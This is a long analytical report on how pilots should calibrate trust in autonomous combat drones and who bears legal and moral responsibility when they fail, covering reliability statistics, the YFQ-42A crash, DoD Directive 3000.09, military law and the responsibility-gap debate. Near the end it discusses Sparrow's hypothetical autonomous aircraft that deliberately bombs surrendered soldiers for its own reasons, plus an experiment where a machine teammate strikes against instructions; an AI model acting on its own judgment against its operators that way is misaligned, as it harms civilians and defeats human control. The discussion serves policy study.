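| 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 99% | 90% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 2,995 |

A pilot who watched a drone perform six tasks a week would need almost a year to see 299, and one error would raise the requirement to 473. A drone that is exactly 99 per cent reliable would complete 299 tasks without an error only about 5 per cent of the time, and one that is 99.9 per cent reliable would still make at least one error about a quarter of the time.

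These figures hold only if the trials are independent and the conditions alike, so they overstate what a pilot can learn. She can learn very little from three hundred quiet patrols about how the drone behaves under jamming. She may also miss some of its errors. If she prevents others by stepping in early, she never learns whether the drone would have recovered.

Pilots therefore have to rely partly on evidence that other people collect. Twenty pilots who each saw 15 tasks could pool 300 observations, provided that somebody recorded the failures as carefully as the successes. Testers can also create rare conditions on purpose. To show 99 per cent reliability in each of five conditions, such as bad weather or a lost data link, they would need nearly 1,500 error-free trials in total. Simulation is the only affordable way to run that many, but the results apply to the real aircraft only as far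 as the simulator behaves like it.

A pilot can't repeat those tests, so she has to trust the testers as well as the drone, much as some Auto-GCAS test pilots trusted that system's developers. That trust is reasonable if testers publish failures along with successes and pilots know which conditions the tests covered.

### When the software changes

Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count of trials to zero, because the earlier ones involved different software, but much of the old record may still apply. A new map display, for example, should not affect how a drone evades missiles. It is harder to be sure about a neural network, because retraining it to improve one manoeuvre can change its behaviour in others.

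Experience is a poor way to discover that an update has made a system less reliable. Suppose a new version cuts a drone's reliability from 99 to 90 per cent. Ten times as many tasks will go wrong, yet a pilot who flies ten tasks with it has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no errors. She may also be slow to lower her trust after one error if she anchors on first impressions, as participants in the F-16 simulator experiment may have done.

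*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about software changes that people assume are safe. Boeing had moved the engines, which altered how the aircraft flew, and added flight-control software to make it handle like the older 737. When a sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed, and airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months. According to the paper, Boeing trusted the new software because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable, and the regulator trusted Boeing.

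This software was not AI, as they acknowledge, but the mistake would be easy to repeat with CCAs. A pilot who watched the formation flights that Stassis reported in November would have evidence about one version of Shield AI's Hivemind software, but almost none about another company's software in an identical airframe. Before her first flight with a new version, she should at least know which functions have changed and which tests the engineers have repeated on it.

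### Simulation first, or flight first?

Christianson and colleagues, two of whom were serving officers, argue that the military should train people about their own behaviour as well as the machine's. They cite research showing that drivers went faster and followed other cars more closely when their cars had anti-lock brakes. Auto-GCAS test pilots similarly worried that the system would lead colleagues to fly lower. Pilots who know about this tendency may be able to correct for it. Christianson and colleagues also recommend monitoring operators and introducing AI in phases, including in training before full certification.

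The article's case for early exposure is weaker. It says that using AI early in training will give future operators confidence, and that repetition will solidify their trust. But repetition with a machine that rarely fails in training could just as easily lead to overtrust. Student pilots would learn more if instructors made the machine fail as it might in combat, and at varying times.

A simulator is the obvious place for pilots to learn when to trust a drone. A pilot can see more failures there in an afternoon than in a year of flying, and can repeat the same failure until she recognises it early. If she trusts the drone too much, she loses only a simulated fight. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall argued for simulation and exercises at a Mitchell Institute roundtable in July 2026, saying, "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time" (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators,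 CCAs starts with simulations*).

The squadron-sized Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is responsible for finding out how CCAs work outside the simulator and is central to preparing them for service. It also worked with Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an Australian drone outside the CCA programme, at the Valiant Shield exercise in the Pacific. The MQ-28 flew with an F-15EX fighter there and took part in a trial of refuelling and rearming at a forward site (D'Urso, 2026, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*).

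In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, put more weight on live flying. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes him as saying that small live events are where "you get the intangibles like trust in the CCA". Crews also learn whether the radio works and whether the target-designation button does what it should. These are strong arguments because a simulator can reproduce only the faults its designers thought of. When AI first flew the X-62A, the aircraft behaved differently from the simulations in some ways.

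Bartlett was referring to Emerald Flag, an exercise focused on networks and command and control that the 96th Test Wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida has led since 2020. Trevithick and Altman reported on 3 December that two Vengeances and two Furies had flown about 1,785 miles from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall to take part. Emerald Flag is the first large exercise for CCAs. Bartlett expected it to include their first live demonstration of a mission from start to finish, as part of an attack with older and newer crewed fighters.

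Emerald Flag has not yet shown anything about trust, because the Air Force had released no results by 5 December. The journey was a useful test of range and planning, but it did not test whether pilots rely on the drones at the right moments.

Even a successful exercise would provide limited evidence. If the four drones completed 100 tasks without an error, that would show at least 97 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, provided that all four were equally reliable. But the Vengeance and the Fury are different aircraft. With 50 tasks each, the exercise would show only that each was at least about 94 per cent reliable, with the same confidence, in the conditions in which it flew.

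Kendall and Bartlett differ mainly in emphasis, since Kendall also wants experience in the field. It is probably better to start in the simulator, where pilots can experience many failures cheaply, because pilots who have only flown live may never have seen a serious one. They can then use live flights to check that the simulator was right, since the drone they learned to trust there may differ somewhat from the real one.

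Other public discussion in 2026 has mostly treated trust as something to increase. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. At the Air Force Association's conference in September, Michael Hiatt of the counter-drone company Epirus said that trust is crucial when an airman has only seconds to respond to a mass of drones. Hiatt wants humans to begin in the loop and eventually move outside it, according to *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026).

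Hiatt is right that an airman with a few seconds can't stop to investigate the system, which makes it more important for her to learn beforehand when not to press the button. Before each simulated attack, an instructor could ask her to predict how many of the drones the weapon will stop, and compare her predictions with the results. If she kept predicting nine out of ten and the weapon kept stopping seven, she would learn that she overestimates it, which a course designed to make her comfortable would probably not teach her.

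## Who answers under present rules when an uncrewed system fails or does harm?

Even well-trained pilots will sometimes rely on a drone that is about to fail. Software cannot stand trial, so those who have to answer for the result may include the pilot, her commanders, the officials who approved the weapon and the company that built it. But American law protects most of them from lawsuits, and the armed forces have often handled honest mistakes with reprimands rather than trials. After a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) crashed in April 2026, the public learned what had gone wrong with the software but not who, if anyone, was at fault.

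### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, announced that the company had paused flight tests and was looking for the root cause. The Air Force had not commented when The Aviationist (2026) published its story. First-generation CCAs can taxi, take off, patrol between waypoints, return to base and land by themselves. After a similar crash in a crewed jet, investigators would ask how the pilot had handled the controls, but software does much of that work in a CCA.

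General Atomics explained the crash on 21 May in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The aircraft was a total loss. A safety review traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software and reviewed the accident jointly with the Air Force, and technical authorities endorsed the changes. YFQ-42A flights resumed about six weeks after the crash.

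Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, draws on an interview with David Alexander, who runs the company's aircraft business. The company's standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The CCA needed a new autopilot that could turn sharply without overstressing the airframe, and the new one had made only about 43 flights. Even if all 43 had been free of faults, they would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it was at least about 93 per cent reliable.

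The new autopilot uses a technique called non-linear inversion, which uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that should produce a required motion. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, those movements may pitch the nose up or down too far, and a drone that has just taken off could crash because it has little height in which to recover. General Atomics did not describe the actual sequence of events.

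The autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy software, the "AI pilot" that chooses manoeuvres to carry out a human's directions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing that software. The crash was therefore not evidence against the AI, and it was fairly easy to tell whose product had failed. Identifying the faulty product would be harder if an AI pilot ordered a manoeuvre that the autopilot then flew badly, because each supplier could blame the other.

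General Atomics and the Air Force publicly blamed a calculation error but did not name anyone responsible for it. They did not explain who had checked the calculation or why earlier tests had missed the error, and General Atomics did not say who bore the cost of the aircraft. An honest mistake in experimental software is not an offence, so there may have been nobody to punish. Without these details, however, outsiders cannot judge whether the error was careless or hard to foresee. General Atomics also helped investigate its own product. That was probably unavoidable, since its engineers know the code best, but both the company and the Air Force had an interest in getting the aircraft flying again before that summer's production decision.

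Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, treated the episode as a success. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes him as saying that the response "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". There is a good case for this approach, because an error that destroys a drone over the desert costs money, while the same error in a squadron could lose a battle or kill someone flying nearby.

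One crash cannot validate it, though. The crash revealed one serious error, but not how many others remain, or whether a simulation could have found this one more cheaply. Testing also reduces operational risk only if it is thorough enough to expose the faults that matter in combat. The Air Force cleared the aircraft for production in June, less than six weeks after it returned to flight. Alexander told Trimble, "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick." If haste contributed to the error, the Air Force shares some responsibility for it.

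The military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, also requires an official of suitable rank to formally accept the risk of a known hazard before the programme exposes people or equipment to it. This creates a record of who made the decision. But an official can only accept the risk of a hazard that someone has identified, and the autopilot error seems to have gone unnoticed beforehand.

### Two inquiries into one accident

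When the Air Force loses an aircraft, it can hold two inquiries. One is a safety investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent future accidents. Investigators can promise confidentiality to witnesses, including employees of the company that built the equipment. The Air Force does not release these confidential statements or the investigators' analysis, and it cannot use either to discipline anyone. This protection, called privilege, is meant to encourage people to admit mistakes.

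An accident investigation under Air Force Instruction 51-307 produces a public report and preserves evidence for claims, lawsuits and disciplinary action. The accident board receives factual material from the safety board, such as flight data and wreckage analysis, but not the confidential testimony. It has to interview witnesses again, without promising them confidentiality.

This division could affect what people learn about trust. Suppose a pilot tells the safety board that she had stopped checking a drone because it had always been right. The Air Force could use this direct evidence of overtrust to improve training. But she has good reason not to repeat the admission to the accident board, because it might end her career. The published reports may therefore understate how often overtrust contributes to accidents, and researchers outside the safety system would have trouble correcting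 for this.

Even the public report has limited legal force. Under a federal statute, 10 U.S.C. 2254, nobody can use the investigators' opinion about the cause as evidence in a civil or criminal case arising from the accident. Lawyers can still use the facts the investigators collected, but they have to prove the cause again.

Two recent reports show what the public usually receives. In August 2025 an MQ-9A Reaper crashed in the Middle East after a 19-hour mission. A remote pilot and a sensor operator were operating the aircraft, and nobody was hurt. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation* identifies the aircraft, the units and the colonel who led the inquiry. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) puts the loss at $23.6 million. The report came out on 13 August 2026, almost a year after the crash.

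The other accident involved crewed aircraft. In July 2025, while a KC-46A tanker was refuelling an F-22, the tanker's boom struck its tail and fell into the Atlantic. Little's *KC-46A aircraft accident investigation report released* gives the board's finding that the nozzle had jammed as the aircraft separated, and estimates the damage at $9,979,567. Nobody was injured in that accident either, and the tanker survived.

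The YFQ-42A was destroyed, and the official explanation of the cause was one sentence in a press release. The comparison is inexact because the YFQ-42A was a prototype flying from its maker's airport, while the Reaper and the tanker belonged to operational units. A six-week inquiry also has an advantage over a year-long one if other aircraft with the same fault are waiting to fly. But once squadrons have CCAs, the pilots who direct them will need more than a press release to know whether the fault could recur.

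### How a board divides the cause

Accident boards can find that a person and a machine both caused a crash. One did so after an F-35A crashed at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida on 19 May 2020. The pilot was landing at night with an automatic speed-hold function engaged, and the jet touched down at 202 knots, about 50 knots too fast. It bounced and began to pitch up and down. The pilot tried to correct this, but the flight-control software moved the tail in conflict with those inputs. The pilot ejected, and the crash destroyed the aircraft, worth about $176 million.

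The board's president named two causes, the excessive landing speed and the conflict between the tail's movements and the pilot's commands. The president also listed factors that had substantially contributed:

- The pilot had left the speed hold on and had not cross-checked the landing in the usual way.
- The helmet display was misaligned, which distracted the pilot.
- The pilot was tired.
- The pilot did not know enough about how the flight-control software worked.

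The president found these facts on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they were more likely than not, and did not assign a percentage of the blame to each. This is sensible in an inquiry into causes, but the report alone is not enough to decide who deserves punishment. The pilot left the speed hold on, but if a pilot doesn't know how the software behaves in a bounce, the fault may lie with the people who wrote the manual and the training course.

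Investigators of a CCA crash would have more parties to consider, including the directing pilot, the makers of the airframe and the AI pilot, and whoever loaded the latest software. The F-35 pilot could describe how the aircraft had responded to the stick, but a pilot directing a CCA from another cockpit may know only what her display showed. Investigators would therefore need a log of her directives, the commands each piece of software issued and the information on her screen. Without the screen record, they could not tell whether she had ignored a warning or never received one.

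### What the weapons directive requires

The main rules on weapons that can act by themselves are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must build these weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and American officials have described the word as flexible, since the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible under the rule. A pilot who approved 20 attacks in a minute could claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgment, and the directive sets no numerical limit that would disprove the claim.

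The policy does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the original 2012 version did not require a "human in the loop" either, and that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

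The rules depend on who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and prioritize targets and decide when to fire. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific group, but a model of aircraft is not. Small differences in what a pilot asks a CCA to do could therefore change the category, as these invented examples show.

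| What the pilot tells the drone to do | Likely category | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one aircraft that she has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack a particular formation of four that she has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any fighter of a certain model in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Intercept missiles fired at her own jet, while she can stop it | Autonomous, supervised, defensive | No, under an exemption |

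An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval twice. Before formal development, the reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. At the second review the three officials have to verify, among other things, that:

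- testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action
- operators can readily understand its interface and have adequate training
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways
- lawyers have completed a legal review
- someone is monitoring for changes in its use or surroundings that could cause failures.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews.

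The YFQ-42A crashed during an early phase called technology maturation and risk reduction. Formal development begins after that phase, so the first review would not yet have been due even if the aircraft had been an autonomous weapon. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any CCA has gone through the process since. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons it reviews, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

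A weapon can also avoid review because of how the military intends to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. A CCA might likewise be able to choose its own targets but be used under a policy that forbids it. A commander who removed that restriction without approval would be violating the directive. But human control can weaken even with the restriction in place. If a pilot with eight drones confirms every request without reading it, the drones still count as semi-autonomous, even though the software is in effect choosing the targets.

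The directive divides the remaining duties among several levels. The Air Force and the other services must test the weapons, retest them after changes, and certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement. Combatant commanders, who run operations in a region, must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and approval. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one must take appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. If a pilot attacks the wrong target because nobody told her that jamming makes the software unreliable, the service may already have failed in its duty to make sure she was trained.

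These duties come close to requiring calibrated trust. Operators and commanders must understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions, and the interface must give transparent feedback on the system's status. But the directive sets no test of whether operators rely on the weapon at the right times. A service could meet the training requirement with a course that teaches pilots the drone's limits, even if they forget those limits under pressure. The directive's definition of failure is more demanding because it includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction as well as broken parts and bad code. Designers therefore have to reduce the risk of operator error instead of leaving the operator to take the blame.

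A software update needs a new senior review only if it makes the weapon substantially different from what the reviewers approved. That could be hard to judge for a retrained neural network. Smaller changes still need enough testing to confirm they have not weakened critical safety features.

Ground robots fall under the directive only if they carry weapons, so the camera-carrying robots at Tyndall appear to be outside it. The directive would apparently cover the robot in AFRL's checkpoint videos, which dazzled a visitor with a strobe light, because it includes non-lethal force and exempts non-lethal autonomous weapons only if they are used against equipment. If the robot decided on its own when to use the light on a person, it would probably need both reviews.

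The directive focuses mainly on "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton told a widely repeated story about a simulated Air Force drone that killed its operator for interfering with its mission. He later explained that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, so the story is not an example of an unintended engagement.

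### A policy under revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. According to Tan, the update was still pending on 24 July. The 2023 text is therefore a reliable guide to the rules up to that date, but a later version may have changed them.

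The order was part of a wider effort to speed up military AI. The Department of War (2026) had already issued a strategy in January for "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". (The Department of Defense has used this second name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.)

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the defense secretary about the dangers of a rushed revision, including friendly fire. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect its own troops and allies if the new rules sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. His concern about testing is especially relevant to CCAs because shorter tests would give pilots less reason to trust the aircraft, however confident they feel.

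Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, also want the revised directive to explicitly cover software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. In *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that the decision to strike increasingly comes from this software, while the Pentagon still tends to look for autonomy in the drone or missile that delivers the force. Their change would close a gap. If a networked program picked the targets and sent each CCA its orders, every aircraft might look semi-autonomous when examined separately, even though no human had chosen a target.

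The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that AI is not used for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and that its use respects civil liberties. Bondar and Mande also believe that it places accountability at every level of command. It does contain those words, but they refer only to these duties and do not cover a commander whose drone hits the wrong building. The memorandum also does not give anyone a right to sue.

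The Air Force has its own guidance, including a 2025 doctrine note on AI, but doctrine advises commanders and does not create offences. Major James Hurley, an F-15 instructor pilot, writes in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (2026) that many of the people involved lack a common understanding of how to assign accountability for AI weapons. He acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal, and the paper is not official policy.

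Hurley proposes that planners keep control of any CCA action whose effects go beyond the immediate fight, such as departing from a planned attack time, accepting more risk or switching on a radar that an enemy could detect. Pilots would control the rest, under explicit written limits. For example, a planner might let a CCA supply sensor data to help identify an aircraft, but require a human to declare the aircraft hostile and give permission to fire.

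This would help investigators as well as pilots, because they could compare what happened with a written rule. It would also put some responsibility on the planners who set the limits. But the plan may not cover a situation that develops in seconds, and Hurley's own reason for keeping humans in charge is that machines do not recognise what an order implies.

### When a mistake becomes an offence

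A pilot or commander can break a rule without committing a crime. The charge that best fits a careless operator is dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for the armed forces. Prosecutors must prove that the operator had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. Neglect here is ordinary negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonably careful person would in the same circumstances.

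If someone dies, the charge may be a more serious one, such as negligent homicide, which also requires only ordinary negligence. Involuntary manslaughter can rest on culpable negligence, which involves disregarding foreseeable danger to others. The code also punishes people who damage military property through neglect, so losing a drone can be an offence.

Suppose a CCA's software is 85 per cent confident that a radar belongs to the enemy, and the pilot approves an attack without opening the sensor data. The radar turns out to be civilian. If her orders required her to check the data, she has probably neglected a duty. If they did not, a court would have to decide whether a reasonably careful pilot with the same training, information and workload would have checked.

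Trust research could then be used as evidence. In the NASA planner experiment, airline pilots left more than half of the recommendations unchecked when they could see an estimate of the chance of success. If trained CCA pilots behaved similarly, it would be hard to argue that a pilot who did not check was unusually careless. Failing to check could still be negligent, but if many pilots did it, that would suggest the display or the training had encouraged overtrust.

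Such proceedings can end without a trial even when a person has disregarded a clear instruction. In April 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an F-16 pilot, bombed Canadian soldiers who were training near Kandahar in Afghanistan, killing four. He believed they were firing at his flight, and he attacked after a controller had told him to hold fire. The Air Force first charged him with involuntary manslaughter but dropped the charge in favour of a disciplinary hearing. In 2004 a general found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and took $5,672 of his pay.

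Equipment failures make blame harder to assign. In October 2015 an Air Force AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. Military investigators found that human errors had combined with failures of procedures and equipment. The aircraft had lost a data link, and when the crew entered the target's coordinates, its sensors at first pointed to an empty field. The military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people, including reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. Investigators concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

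The usual form of the doctrine of command responsibility makes a commander liable for her subordinates' war crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not easily apply to a CCA, because a drone has no intentions and cannot commit a crime. If no human committed one either, there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for.

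A commander can still be liable for her own decisions. If she ordered CCAs to fly in conditions in which they had never been tested, or let pilots use them without the required training, she could be derelict in her duty. The case against her might be stronger than the one against the pilot, since she had more time to think. But a prosecutor would have to prove what she knew about the software's limits, and her knowledge would depend on what the testers and the company had told her.

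Civilian engineers at a company in California are harder to prosecute than the pilot because military law generally does not apply to them. Prosecutors could charge an engineer who knowingly falsified test results with fraud, but an honest coding error would normally have no criminal consequences. The pilot, who made the last decision, is therefore the easiest person to hold criminally liable, even if the decisive mistake came much earlier.

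### Why lawsuits usually fail

An injured airman normally cannot sue the government. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members cannot recover damages from the government for injuries that arise from their service. She could sue the manufacturer, but it would probably raise the government contractor defence.

This defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia but drowned in the cockpit. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000, but he lost on appeal. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court then ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

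1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that the government chooses between safety and combat performance when it approves a design, and that juries should not be able to overrule that choice by making the supplier pay. Suppliers would also pass the cost on through higher prices. The dissenting justices objected that Congress had considered giving contractors this protection but had not done so.

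The defence is harder to apply to software that learns than to a hatch, because the government can approve a drawing of a hatch, but nobody writes down in advance every manoeuvre a neural network will choose. If the specification requires only that a drone "avoid collisions", the company has made most of the design decisions itself, and a court might find the specification too vague to support the defence. If the specification set a precise limit on how close the drone could fly to another aircraft and the software broke it, the software did not conform to the specification. A company might do best under *Boyle* if the government had approved in detail the training method, the test results and the limits on the software's behaviour.

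An error like the one in the YFQ-42A's autopilot could therefore make the company liable if it injured someone. A miscalculated centre of gravity is more likely to be a departure from the specification than a choice the government made. But the Air Force's review of the corrected software might help the company in a later case, because the company could argue that the government had examined and approved the design. Courts have refused to count a rubber stamp as approval, so the outcome would depend on how closely the reviewers had examined the software.

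NSPM-11 could strengthen this argument. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This sensibly protects a pilot who needs to know which version she is flying with, but it would also give contractors a record of official approval for each material change.

A civilian's chances depend on where the harm occurs.

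| Person harmed | Claim against the government | Claim against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Airman on duty | Barred by *Feres* | Possible, but *Boyle* may defeat it |
| Delivery driver hurt by a robot at a US base | Possible if an employee was negligent and no exception applies | Possible, but *Boyle* may defeat it |
| Civilian hit by a CCA in combat abroad | Barred by exceptions for combat and for foreign countries | Courts may bar it as well |

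The driver would sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers negligence by federal employees. She could not sue the guard personally, because the law protects employees from liability for acts within their jobs. The government could argue that using the robot was a policy choice, which the act exempts from such claims. Her claim would be stronger if the guard had ignored a clear rule, such as one requiring him to step in before the robot used its light.

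The closest precedent for civilians harmed abroad involves a highly automated weapon system. In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Relatives and others sued the government and companies that helped build Aegis, alleging that the system was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat. Four years later the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

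## Is it fair to blame the pilot for what the machine did?

When a drone does harm, it is fair to blame the pilot for relying on it only if she could have known that it was unreliable in those conditions and had time to act. She doesn't deserve punishment just because she may be the easiest person to punish. Some Air Force pilots seem ready to accept more responsibility than this standard requires, at least for machines they regard as immature.

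### Pilots as parents

In *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The interviews were semi-structured, with set topics and room to follow up on what each pilot said. The researchers then looked for themes across the interviews.

The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine teammate that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might not trust it less if it acted unethically. But once they felt it had matured, unethical behaviour would probably lower their trust. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had processed the situation, although they doubted they could. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve.

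Lopez and colleagues point out that this leaves two kinds of machine, an infantilised one that cannot bear moral responsibility and an advanced one that may be too complex to understand. A pilot could not sensibly hold either kind of teammate to account.

The comparison with parents is also misleading in one respect. Parents answer for a young child partly because they raised it, whereas engineers write a drone's software and testers approve it. The pilot is more like a babysitter, who has to supervise the child for an evening. She would be closer to a parent if she had helped to train the software.

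If a pilot already expects a new drone to make mistakes, forgiving one more could be reasonable, since it may give her little reason to trust the drone less. But if she blames her own directions for what was really a software error, she will keep overtrusting the drone, which could be dangerous.

Interviews like these are good at revealing how pilots think. A questionnaire with fixed answers would probably not have offered parenthood as an option. But the interviews cannot show how common a view is. Even a random sample of 14 pilots would have a 23 per cent chance of missing a view held by one pilot in ten. The pilots were also predicting their reactions, which people often get wrong. Asking them about "teammates" may have encouraged them to think of the machine as a person.

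An experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that people may not be so forgiving. In *Towards Ethical AI*, 40 teams, each of two people and an autonomous teammate, completed three missions. In each mission the machine did something ethical or unethical, then apologised or denied wrongdoing. The unethical machine lost people's trust, and neither an apology nor a denial restored it. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, describe the violation as an air strike that caused significant collateral damage after the team had been told to avoid it. To test the pilots' prediction more fairly, researchers could tell half of the participants that the machine was still learning.

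The pilots wanted an explanation more than an apology, and they may have been right to. Lyons and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a robot departed from its operator's plan. When the robot explained which observation had made it change course, people's opinion of its ability did not fall. But changing a route for a good reason is very different from killing civilians, and explaining the deaths may only confirm that the machine should not have been there.

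### A gap in responsibility

If the pilot is not to blame for a machine's mistake, perhaps nobody is. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this would happen more and more often with machines that learn. He held that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.

Ordinary machines fit this rule fairly well. The operator is responsible as long as the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. The operating manual, which for a candle is common knowledge, gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do.

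Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records what different kinds of terrain look like and how hard each was to cross. It uses these records to choose a route and falls into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover was acting on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly blamed. He adds that reinforcement learning makes some errors unavoidable, because the machine improves by trial and error.

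This argument is strongest for software that keeps learning while people use it. If the Air Force keeps a drone's software unchanged between updates, testers can examine the version that pilots will fly with. They still cannot directly read what a neural network has learned, or test it in every situation, so this reduces the problem but does not remove it.

A more serious objection is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they do not control the outcome. Suppose a commander knows that a drone misidentifies 3 per cent of targets. She cannot know which attacks will go wrong, but she can be asked to justify accepting that error rate. Matthias dismisses statistics as an answer because they do not guarantee that a particular machine will work. But he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise a machine's dangers, and replies that there may be no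 safer machine to sell. That reply works better for exploring Mars than for an air strike, where a commander can often send a crewed aircraft or call off the attack.

Matthias has since looked for ways to close the gap. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense. The Irish Times (2023) later reported his argument that closing the gap means tackling large companies such as Google and Apple.

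Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a stronger conclusion about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It makes no targeting error and has its own reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. His argument has five steps:

1. A war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin.
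2. The makers are not responsible if they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong target, or if it was autonomous enough to make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible for choices that the machine really made.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

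Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons for which this would be typical. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot bear full responsibility for them.

Like the pilots, Sparrow compares the machine to a child. Blaming programmers for what an autonomous machine does, he writes, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. A grown child takes over that responsibility, but Sparrow doubts that a machine ever could. If he is right, nobody takes over from pilots who stop feeling responsible for a drone once it seems mature.

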